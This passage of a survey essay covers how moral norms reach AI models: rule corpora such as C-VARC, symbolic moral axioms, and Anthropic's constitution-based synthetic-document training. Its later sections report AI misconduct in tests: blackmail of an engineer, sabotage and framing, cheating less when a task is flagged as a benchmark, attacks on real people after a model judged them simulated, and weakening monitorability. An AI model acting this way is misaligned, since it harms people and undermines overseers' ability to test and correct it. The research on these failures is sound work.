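In an earlier workshop abstract of the same title, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum report a 20-point improvement in F1 over the previous best result, which came from an older language model. GPT-4 judging directly scores about as well as the formulas, so nearly all of that improvement came from the better language model. The explicit features mainly help predict how divided people will be, reducing the error by about two thirds. Part of this reduction is probably due to fitting the regressions to people's answers, which GPT-4 hadn't seen.

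The last row of the table shows that people's own estimates of the repair costs predicted their judgements better than GPT-4's estimates did, even though GPT-4's were more accurate and people's were often too high. This makes sense if people judge Hank by what they believe the damage costs. A system that predicts moral opinion may have to copy people's factual errors, whereas one meant to give good judgements should correct them.

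The workshop abstract also describes a test of whether GPT-4 relies on the features it lists as important. The researchers wrote counterfactual scenarios that vary a feature, then asked GPT-4 to judge each version directly. If GPT-4 lists the size of the offer but judges Hank the same way whether he receives $10 or $1 million, the list doesn't faithfully explain its judgement. This test is unnecessary for the formula, since its inputs affect the result by construction.

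*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to situations for which no formula exists. Its system, COMETH, covers Gert's rules against killing, deceiving and breaking the law. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios with GPT-4's help, and 101 people said whether they would blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. For each type of action, such as stealing or euthanasia, COMETH groups scenarios that people judged in similar ways. A language model then lists yes-or-no features that distinguish the groups, and training gives each feature a readable weight. COMETH assigns a scenario to the group whose features fit it best and predicts that group's most common answer.

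In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The features COMETH records include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". The best-fitting group scores 1.02 and the runner-up 0.74. COMETH predicts support, the answer that 59% of participants gave.

But the description doesn't describe the stranger as armed. Unless the label refers to the farmer, the language model made up a fact that could excuse the shooting. Because the features are readable, a reader can spot this mistake and remove the feature, whereas in an opaque model it could go unnoticed. If "armed attacker" adds over 0.28 more to the first group's score than to the runner-up's, removing it moves the scenario to the other group.

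COMETH matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%, so those models did no better than chance. This comparison doesn't show that COMETH would beat a strong current model.

### Norm frames with moral axioms

Olson and Forbus (2023) built a system that can reject what people teach it, to deal with the bad inputs that Olson warned about. The system, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, expresses norms in formal logic and judges them without a neural network.

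The system stores each norm in a "norm frame" that specifies a behaviour, the context in which the norm applies, and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). The frame also has a slot for how common the behaviour is, which is not used here. For example, the frame for the norm against smoking indoors has the context that a person is in a house, the behaviour that this person smokes, and the evaluation "impermissible".

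The system learns ordinary norms from testimony, which consists of reports that something is wrong or acceptable. It combines these reports into a lower and an upper limit on how certain each norm is, and accepts the norm if the average of the two limits is at least 0.9. Conflicting reports lower the certainty.

Moral axioms are norm frames that the system never learns or revises. Olson and Forbus used five. Four forbid harming someone, treating people unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth makes helping others obligatory. The system uses them to judge specific acts, as in this proof about kicking a dog:

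1. Harming an agent is impermissible in every context (axiom).
2. A dog is an agent.
3. Kicking an agent is a way of harming an agent.
4. Kicking a dog is therefore a way of harming an agent.
5. Whatever falls under an impermissible kind of act is itself impermissible, so kicking a dog is impermissible.

Anything the system proves this way overrides what it has learned, so its verdict on kicking dogs stays the same no matter how many people say that kicking dogs is good.

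Olson and Forbus tested this with questions from research on children's moral development, which distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. They reversed all the norms to create an "Inverted World" in which teachers say that hitting people and eating with one's fingers are both obligatory. A good system should adopt the reversed conventions but reject the reversed moral norms.

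| Type of norm | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, because its background knowledge linked this to harm. The perfect score on prohibitions is impressive, but the researchers had some control over it. They added concepts to the knowledge base by hand when an axiom required them, and where earlier studies disagreed about whether something was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted the axioms.

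The failures on obligations occur because obligations, unlike prohibitions, carry over only from specific acts to more general ones. A ban on harm covers specific acts such as kicking, hitting and stabbing. A duty to donate once a year implies a duty to help once a year, but a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to share your lunch, since you could help in some other way. In the Inverted World, where sharing was taught to be wrong, the system therefore had no proof that it wasn't.

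This system comes closest to making the whole chain of inference inspectable, because a person can read each axiom, fact and step and see which one to dispute. If someone deletes the axiom against harm, and no other axiom covers kicking dogs, the verdict provably falls back on whatever people have taught the system. Editing a taught norm that conflicts with an axiom provably leaves the verdict unchanged. Deleting the fact that a dog is an agent would also remove the proof, so some of the system's moral verdicts depend on entries that look like plain facts.

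However, the system can judge an act only if its knowledge base contains the relevant concepts, whereas Delphi answers almost anything a visitor types. Olson and Forbus accept that the missing knowledge must be added and plan to explore ways of learning commonsense knowledge, including the work behind ATOMIC 2020.

The axioms also have no exceptions, so when a surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, the system can prove both that the cut is obligatory and that it is forbidden. Olson and Forbus consider such contradictions useful because they identify moral dilemmas, which a further step could resolve by comparing degrees of harm. They didn't build that step here. The system would presumably also forbid shooting the bear, since a bear is as much an agent as a dog, and the duty to help doesn't extend to the more specific act of saving a child.

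## C-VARC: a rule corpus built on Chinese values

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of values that the Chinese Communist Party had already published. Its Chinese Value Rule Corpus contains 257,609 rules of thumb, compared with Social Chemistry's 292,000, and files each rule under one or more of the listed values. The repositories described so far didn't start from a list of approved values, and most of their moral judgements came from crowd workers in the United States or from an American company's model.

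### The official list

The Chinese Communist Party announced 12 "core socialist values" at its congress in 2012. China Daily (2017), a state newspaper, calls them principles "summarized by central authorities". The Party document *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (2013), translated by DigiChina, sorts them into three levels. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society, and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are standards for individuals.

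The document's stated aim is to "concentrate a value consensus" through schools, laws and the media, so the list was normative from the start rather than a survey of what Chinese people value. Local officials also promoted the values, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes riddles and Spring Festival lanterns that carried them.

Wu and colleagues kept the three levels and 12 core values and added 50 narrower "derived values", such as consistency between words and actions. They also gave each core value a short definition. Freedom, for example, is "individual autonomy and choice within the legal framework". A reader who thinks conscience can justify breaking an unjust law can dispute the phrase "within the legal framework".

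China's 2023 rules for generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require services offered to the mainland public to uphold the core socialist values. They exempt research that isn't offered to the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in December 2025 that national standards also mandate labelling and sampling procedures for training data, but that it was unclear how far companies would follow them.

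### Who wrote and checked the rules

Language models did most of the work of turning 12 words into a quarter of a million rules.

1. Wu and colleagues collected about 233,000 Chinese-language scenarios. Three quarters came from crawling the web, and the rest from sources such as the Party newspaper People's Daily and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. A model removed scenarios that had nothing to do with the values.
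2. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, extracted rules from the scenarios. From a report of robbed tombs near a village, it wrote "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior." After filtering, this step gave 190,678 rules.
3. A model picked another 71,411 rules that fitted the framework from Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), an English-language collection for judging chatbots' replies.
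4. Qwen assigned values to every rule.
5. Forty people with backgrounds in AI or philosophy checked 36,000 of the rules.
6. Qwen checked the remaining rules, with five human-checked examples as a guide each time, and a program then deleted near-duplicates.

More than a quarter of C-VARC's initial rules came from English-language collections. That probably explains why the published samples include "Supporting Hitler is wrong" under civility and a rule favouring socialised healthcare under harmony.

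The human reviewers decided whether each rule concerned the listed values, conflicted with them, had the right form and made complete sense. Two people checked each rule, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa above 0.85). This shows that they applied the framework in the same way, but it doesn't show that they shared its values. Each person reviewed 1,800 rules in about three hours, or about one every six seconds.

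Qwen followed the same instructions but behaved quite differently. Qwen's figures in this table are the published totals minus the human results.

| | People | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked | 36,000 | 226,089 |
| Removed | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Rewritten | 4.0% | 17.0% |

If the 36,000 human-reviewed rules are typical of the corpus, Qwen kept thousands of rules that people would have rejected and rewrote tens of thousands that people would have left unchanged. An early version of the paper described the whole corpus as human-annotated. The October 2026 version more accurately describes only the 36,000 as human-reviewed. Those are the better starting point for a user who wants rules that people have checked.

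### From rules to test scenarios

Wu and colleagues found that a model wrote more varied test scenarios when its prompt included specific rules as well as the name of a value. For the rule of law, adding rules raised the average distance in meaning between scenarios from 0.44 to 0.80. Across all 12 values, the average rose from 0.71 to 0.78, although scenarios about democracy became less varied.

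To compare C-VARC with the English-language collections, the researchers paired C-VARC rules with English-language rules that contradict them on six sensitive themes. Qwen wrote five scenarios for each pair. Each scenario had three responses: one that follows the C-VARC rule, one that follows the English-language rule, and a distractor. Seven models and five Chinese annotators answered all 170 scenarios. The annotators hadn't worked on the corpus and didn't know where the options came from. The table gives the results by theme, taken from an early version of the paper, with an example of each kind of pair.

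| Theme (scenarios) | C-VARC rule | Opposing rule | Models choosing C-VARC | People choosing C-VARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (15) | Do not sell drugs | It's fine to sell drugs | 99.6% | 100% |
| Suicide (30) | Suicide should never be encouraged | A rule permitting suicide | 95% | 97% |
| Firearms (35) | Civilians should not carry guns | People should be allowed to own guns | 86% | 98% |
| Prejudice (5) | Do not discriminate based on skin color | Avoid people with very dark skin | 81% | 80% |
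| Surrogacy (35) | Surrogacy is unethical | It's good to help others have children via surrogacy | 68% | 96% |
| Politics (50) | Supporting communism is good | You shouldn't try to implement a communist government | 50% | 86% |

In the October 2026 version, the models average at least 72% on the non-political themes. Wu and colleagues present the results as evidence that C-VARC captures Chinese values better than the other collections do, but the first two rows don't show that. Few Americans approve of selling drugs either, and the English-language collections contain many rules against it. The researchers deliberately picked opposing rules, so the test compares C-VARC with some of the strangest entries in those collections. Drawing rules at random from each collection would have been fairer.

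The rows on guns, surrogacy and communism are more informative, because people in different countries disagree about these. On surrogacy and politics, the models chose the C-VARC option far less often than the annotators did. In the early version, Wu and colleagues wrote that Chinese models consistently matched C-VARC better than Western ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao did so on politics, at 80% and 86%, but Qwen chose the C-VARC option only 39% of the time, less often than GPT-4o and Llama 3 (both 47%). The same model had screened most of the corpus for conflicts with the official values, so it could apply a standard when told to, but it often chose a different option when simply asked what to do.

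The researchers also used C-VARC to generate dilemmas. One program found pairs of rules on similar subjects, and another estimated whether the two rules contradict each other. This gave 80,901 pairs, and Qwen wrote five dilemmas for each, for a total of 404,505. The researchers gave 10,998 of these dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models disagreed on 65% of them. Some disagreements didn't divide the models by country of origin. When a dilemma set duties to one's own citizens against equal treatment of foreigners, Qwen and GPT-4o put citizens first, while DeepSeek and Claude chose equal treatment.

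But some of the supposed conflicts aren't conflicts. In one published example, the program rated "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" 99% likely to be a contradiction, even though a person can follow both rules.

### Training a model with the rules

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the rules help train a model. They had a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write 5,000 user questions. In one condition they gave it only the name of a value and a type of situation, and in the other they also gave it a rule from C-VARC. The teacher then answered each question without being given the value or the rule, and they trained small student models on the questions and answers.

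On CMoralEval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of moral judgement, Qwen3-8B scored 81.5% before training, 83.1% after training on questions based on values alone, and 86.1% after training on questions based on rules. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53% after training on the values-only questions and 66% after training on the rule-based ones. Showing the teacher the rule again while it answered made no real difference. Training Qwen to recite the rules raised its score only to 83.0% on average.

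The rules therefore improved the questions, while the moral content of the answers came from DeepSeek. If a reader reversed C-VARC's rule on surrogacy, the teacher would probably still write questions about surrogacy and answer them as before, so the student might learn much the same view. People can correct the corpus, but in this design their corrections don't directly change the model's verdicts.

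### The morals that people and models draw from stories

Qwen's main role in building C-VARC was to derive general rules from accounts of events. One account describes a widow with a seriously ill daughter. An acquaintance helped her claim benefits, collected donations and found a businessman to pay for the daughter's treatment and university education. From this, Qwen produced the rule "Helping the underprivileged is commendable behavior." Another reader might have drawn a different rule from the same account, such as that a family shouldn't have to depend on a rich stranger.

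Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the morals that people and models draw from stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages, which did not include Chinese. For each of the 196 texts, three people living in a matching country wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models each wrote one moral per text after being told to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in that country. Wu and Piper then scored how similar pairs of morals were in meaning.

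Morals written by two people who read the same story in the same language had an average similarity of 0.43. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly more similar to the human ones, at 0.47, while the smaller models did worse. The two larger models' answers seem to fall near the middle of the human range. They also repeated themselves across languages. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of its 14 morals.

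Wu and Piper conclude that models flatten cultural differences, since most of the models' morals varied less from language to language than people's did. 

That conclusion needs some caution, because the morals people wrote hardly varied by culture either. Morals from two people in different language groups were only about 0.01 less similar than morals from two people in the same group. The paper gives two p-values for that gap, 0.054 and 0.005, so its statistical significance is unclear. Nearly all the human variety came from differences between individuals. The models mainly lacked this individual disagreement, since a single model writing one moral per text has no equivalent of it.

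In a second survey, with over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred morals by people from their own culture to those by people from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's to both. Many of the checks on these repositories test whether people like an entry, so they could favour a collection with a narrower range of views.

Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. The models' morals overused the common values and underused rarer ones such as power and hedonism. According to GPT-4o, 36% of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 3% of the models' morals. Gemini put the human figure at 5%. Such a large disagreement over the same 588 sentences is a reason to be wary of C-VARC's value labels, which mostly rest on Qwen's judgement.

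### Official, expert and crowd sources

C-VARC makes its choice of values explicit by starting from an official list. Anyone can see that patriotism is among the 12 values, find out who put it there, and object. Social Chemistry has no such list, but its builders also made a choice when they decided where to find situations and workers. Nobody decided that American manners should be the standard, and separate studies were needed to show how much the sampling mattered.

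Experts offer another starting point. Gert's ten rules in Delphi-Hybrid and the axioms of Olson and Forbus are as explicit as the Party's list, and they come with arguments that a reader can dispute, so nobody has to accept them on authority. But an expert's categories can still fit poorly with what people think. For example, one Dutch reader gave "Fate always finds you" as the moral of a Korean novel, which is hard to place among Schwartz's ten values.

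Listing the values explicitly also doesn't show how the rules were chosen. More than half of C-VARC's initial rules are lessons that Qwen drew from crawled web pages. The 12 values are broad enough to fit very different rules, so the choice of rules probably affects a model's answers more than the list of values does.

### Three questions about one rule

None of the 12 values mentions surrogacy, yet C-VARC contains the rule that surrogacy is unethical. Three questions about this norm each need different evidence: whether the corpus records it correctly, whether people widely hold it, and whether a model should follow it.

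C-VARC's instructions for reviewers give the example of a rule that it is good to propose ideas about compensating surrogate mothers. Reviewers were to mark it as contrary to Chinese values and replace it with "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles." The new sentence may correctly record how the researchers interpret the official values, but it no longer records what the original writer thought, and a reader of the finished corpus can't tell that anyone disagreed. Human reviewers found only 204 such conflicts in 36,000 rules, but these are likely to be the cases where people's opinions differ most.

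The five annotators chose the option against surrogacy 96% of the time, which is some evidence that the norm is widely held. But five people recruited online can't represent a country, and even the 613 annotators in the ValuePrism study were too few to compare many groups. A representative survey could settle the question.

No survey could settle whether a model should follow the norm. A company that serves the public in China has a legal reason to respect the official values that a developer elsewhere lacks, but that doesn't show that a woman who carries a baby for her sister does wrong. A model could accurately tell a user that Chinese annotators mostly disapprove of surrogacy without judging whether it is wrong.

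## Stories and documents generated from a written constitution

Anthropic starts from the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, a much longer document than the list of 12 values that C-VARC starts from. It has language models expand the constitution into blog posts, podcast transcripts, stories and conversations, then trains Claude on the results. People wrote the norms and the reasons for them, but models wrote most of the examples that apply them.

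### The constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is an essay written mainly for Claude to learn from. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. Unlike an earlier constitution, which was a list of separate principles, it gives reasons, because Anthropic expects a model that understands a rule's purpose to apply it better in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic warns that a model trained to rigidly follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" might come to see itself as something that follows procedures instead of helping people. Anthropic still keeps absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as requests for help with a bioweapons attack.

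Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Claude uses it to generate training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, suitable responses, and rankings of possible responses. Anyone may reuse the constitution's text for any purpose.

Part of this became public by accident in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The model had clearly learned the text, but it may not follow the norms it can recite.

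It can also be hard to tell whether a model is following a document that leaves so much to judgement. Commenters under Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong argued that a model with complicated values can always find a plausible justification for defying people, whereas everyone would recognise defiance as a failure in a model trained simply to obey.

### Model spec midtraining

"Model spec" is another name for a constitution. In May 2026, Li and others introduced model spec midtraining, which adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on many documents about its spec. This stage is meant to influence what the model later learns from example conversations, which can never cover every situation.

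In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried this general approach with invented norms that could not have appeared in pretraining data. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages.

1. The researchers wrote a short specification. In one version, dispatchers follow a charter with seven clauses, based on egalitarian principles. In another, they maximise profit.
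2. They generated a large set of documents from it, varying the type of document, the subject and the intended reader.
3. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text and trained a pretrained model to predict the next word of both.
4. They trained the model on general example conversations, so that it would follow instructions.
5. They trained it on 8,192 examples of crew assignments. In every one, the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew.

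The examples in step 5 fit either motive. To find out which motive a model had learned, the researchers gave it new cases in which the charter required a more expensive crew. GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, followed the charter 90% of the time when trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when trained on the profit documents. Both versions were trained on identical examples, so the documents caused the difference. Baines and colleagues credit Li's team with first showing that such documents can improve behaviour in situations the examples don't cover.

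### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic turned to this kind of training after some of its models attempted blackmail in a test. In the fictional scenario, a model handles a company's email, which shows that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people in such situations up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

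*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, attributes the misbehavior to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, so a model acting on its own relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably including a lot of science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

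To change these expectations, the researchers generated new reading material.

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides these into several thousand narrower types. One is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
3. It drafts documents of each type with the constitution in view. Some should be neutral or even critical of the constitution, but any words they attribute to Claude must conform to it.
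4. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it to fit the constitution better.
5. A final round of scoring removes documents that are still inconsistent with the constitution.

The first stories came from a simpler prompt, which gave a pretrained model the constitution, a statement that Claude had written a story in the same spirit, and a title for the model to continue from. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and showed them setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail. Adding the later set to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

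With a large collection of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a big drop given that the text doesn't mention the test. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and resorted to blackmail less. This is encouraging, but the models had read different amounts of text, and more reading could improve all three results without one causing another. The models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" rather than "what do you think", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The documents may partly have taught the models facts about a character called Claude without making them fully adopt that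 character's views.

### Answers with and without ethical deliberation

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations. They generated thousands of scenarios much like the blackmail test, in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, and kept only answers in which it declined to do so. In a second version, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted them before training. These answers discussed the model's values and ethics at greater length. In one, the model reasons that changing performance data would amount to falsifying records.

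The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines after ethical deliberation | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |
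| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Anthropic concludes that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The gap between 15% and 3% is striking because the AI declined in every training example, and a check with equal numbers of conversations gave similar results. But the added instructions also favoured honesty, transparency and deference to people, so the second set of answers may have taught somewhat different values as well as giving more reasons. A cleaner test would have varied only the amount of explanation.

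The advice in the last two rows is further from the test, because the user faces the dilemma. In a published example, a security architect for a power grid wants defensive software to act without waiting for human approval, which is currently required for any action that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an automated response that cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to pick a new threshold, but asks whether anyone fixed the cause of the earlier blackout and suggests letting software take small, reversible steps while people approve the serious ones.

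Claude wrote these conversations by generating a dilemma from a section of the constitution, improving the user's message, drafting an answer, and then rewriting the answer with that section in view. The last step mattered most, since without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional data.

Training on just 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it carried over better to other situations. The model trained on the advice had the best score for overall misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in other situations. A good result in the broader audit is better evidence that a model has learned something general than a low blackmail rate alone.

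### When the examples disagree with the documents

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give responses that score well. But they used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which was also a goal of the constitution. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

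To test the effect of later training that conflicts with the charter, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

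Documents also only partly made up for missing examples of a rule. The researchers trained models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing models obeying those two clauses with general descriptions of obedience to them. Much of the benefit therefore came from the examples inside the documents, and less from the statement of the rule.

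In another experiment, reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases nearly erased the documents' effect in a model that answered without step-by-step reasoning. A version that reasoned step by step sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues used a much simpler training process than a commercial developer would, and warn that it may not represent what AI companies do. Pretraining also provides plenty of support for honesty and the wrongness of blackmail, but none for a charter about trading ships. Still, their results make it risky to assume that adding good documents can make up for careless examples.

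*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable evidence. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, including one for which about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs behaving well when the stakes were high. This model chose the worse of two actions 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. The researchers had written the documents to match the test scenarios, which could explain part of the difference. But on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the rate was also lower, at 6% compared with 40%. After both models had the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were 9% with the documents and 34% without. However, picking the better of two options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task that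 offers incentives to misbehave.

### How this compares with symbolic knowledge distillation

Like the method behind ATOMIC-10x, Anthropic's process passes knowledge along as filtered, readable text. The two differ mainly in where the content comes from. For ATOMIC-10x, it came from GPT-3 itself, and a critic trained on human ratings filtered it. Claude works from norms that people at Anthropic wrote in a constitution, which is also the standard for filtering.

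This makes clear who wrote the norms, but only at the top level. The constitution doesn't set a threshold for automated action on a power grid, so Claude had to work out what it implied for that case, and another model learned from Claude's interpretation. Anyone can read the constitution and object to a sentence in it, but the thousands of interpretations probably have at least as much influence on how a model behaves. The same is probably true of C-VARC.

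Outsiders can see few of these interpretations. Kutasov and colleagues published their main prompts, some excerpts and one complete advice conversation chosen at random, but not the collection of more than 300 million tokens. Another group could use the prompts and the constitution to generate a similar collection, but couldn't check the one that Anthropic used. Baines and colleagues give sample documents and details of their method. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and tests, so other researchers can look for a bad document, remove it and retrain. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, so few readers could afford to start from scratch, but adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

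An edit to the constitution affects Claude only after Anthropic generates new text and trains Claude on it. Readers can send feedback, and Anthropic intends to keep revising the document, but only the company can train Claude on a correction.

### Do models draw the intended lesson?

A story conveys a norm indirectly. If an AI in a story discovers fraud, reports it to a manager and waits, a model trained on the story might learn that AIs should raise concerns through proper channels, or only that patient characters get happy endings. The Moral Stories dataset had a similar problem, because a story's ending usually revealed its label.

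*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the moral of a fable. Its public collection has 709 fables, each with five possible morals. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf replies that the crane should be grateful to have got its head out of his mouth. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." A wrong one is "Desperation can turn foes into allies", which fits the beginning of the story but not the end.

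The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For nearly every model, the most common mistake was choosing a moral that GPT-4o had written after seeing only the story's opening. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 71.7% when the researchers made irrelevant changes, swapping the characters, adding stray adjectives and inserting empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact".

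In another version, the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this only 30% of the time. In about a fifth of its wrong answers, it picked a moral it had marked false when judging it separately. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 38%. The models seem to have chosen the nearest available moral even when they had already marked it false.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But the models had probably seen many of the fables with their morals in pretraining, so the 84.8% probably overstates their understanding. Some fables were also ambiguous to people. After human checkers reviewed the collection, the researchers replaced at least one option for 152 of the 709 fables.

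Training on thousands of stories is also different from choosing a moral in a quiz, because an occasional misreading would hardly matter in training. The danger is that the model might misread many stories in the same way, such as by giving too much weight to how they begin. Anthropic's practice of narrating a character's reasons should help, because it leaves less for the model to infer.

Stories can also influence models in unintended ways. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, placed negative stories in models' prompts before asking them standard questions about right and wrong. The 300 stories covered killings adapted from real criminal cases and everyday wrongs such as deception and invasions of privacy. Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% after it read the violent stories. A few models were nearly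 unaffected, and some scores rose. In simulated counselling, a model that had read about bullying and betrayal told a student not to expect help from teachers or classmates.

The main comparison was between negative stories and no stories. A long prompt can worsen a model's answers whatever its content, so neutral stories of the same length would have been a better baseline. Two other results suggest that content did matter. First-person stories had a larger effect than third-person versions of the same events, and stories about mistreating vulnerable people damaged answers on that subject the most.

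A story in a prompt affects only the current conversation, while training changes the model itself. Tice and colleagues' experiment is more relevant here because they also trained a model on documents about AIs behaving badly. That model's rate of bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and didn't change on the others. After later safety training, it behaved better than a model that hadn't been trained on the extra documents, possibly because a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour is is easier to train out of it. If so, developers can't predict a story's effect on the finished model by reading the story, so they have to test the model.

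### When a model suspects a test

Those tests are hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The constitution includes a norm that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but an ordinary test can't show whether Claude follows that norm.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct check on Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls it tentative. But a simple formula shows how much such a difference could matter:

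$$m = s \cdot c_{\text{suspects}} + (1 - s) \cdot c_{\text{doesn't}}$$

Here $m$ is the overall rate of cheating, $s$ is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and the two $c$ terms are its rates of cheating when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. If those rates are 7% and 34%, and the model suspects a test in 90% of tests but 10% of real tasks, it would cheat in about 10% of tests and 31% of real tasks. The 90% and 10% shares are invented, and developers don't know the true ones.

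Suspicion of being tested does seem to affect what recent models do. Using interpretability tools in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

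In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

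Developers could partly make up for doubtful tests by monitoring models in real use, typically with a second model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. But monitoring is also getting harder. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

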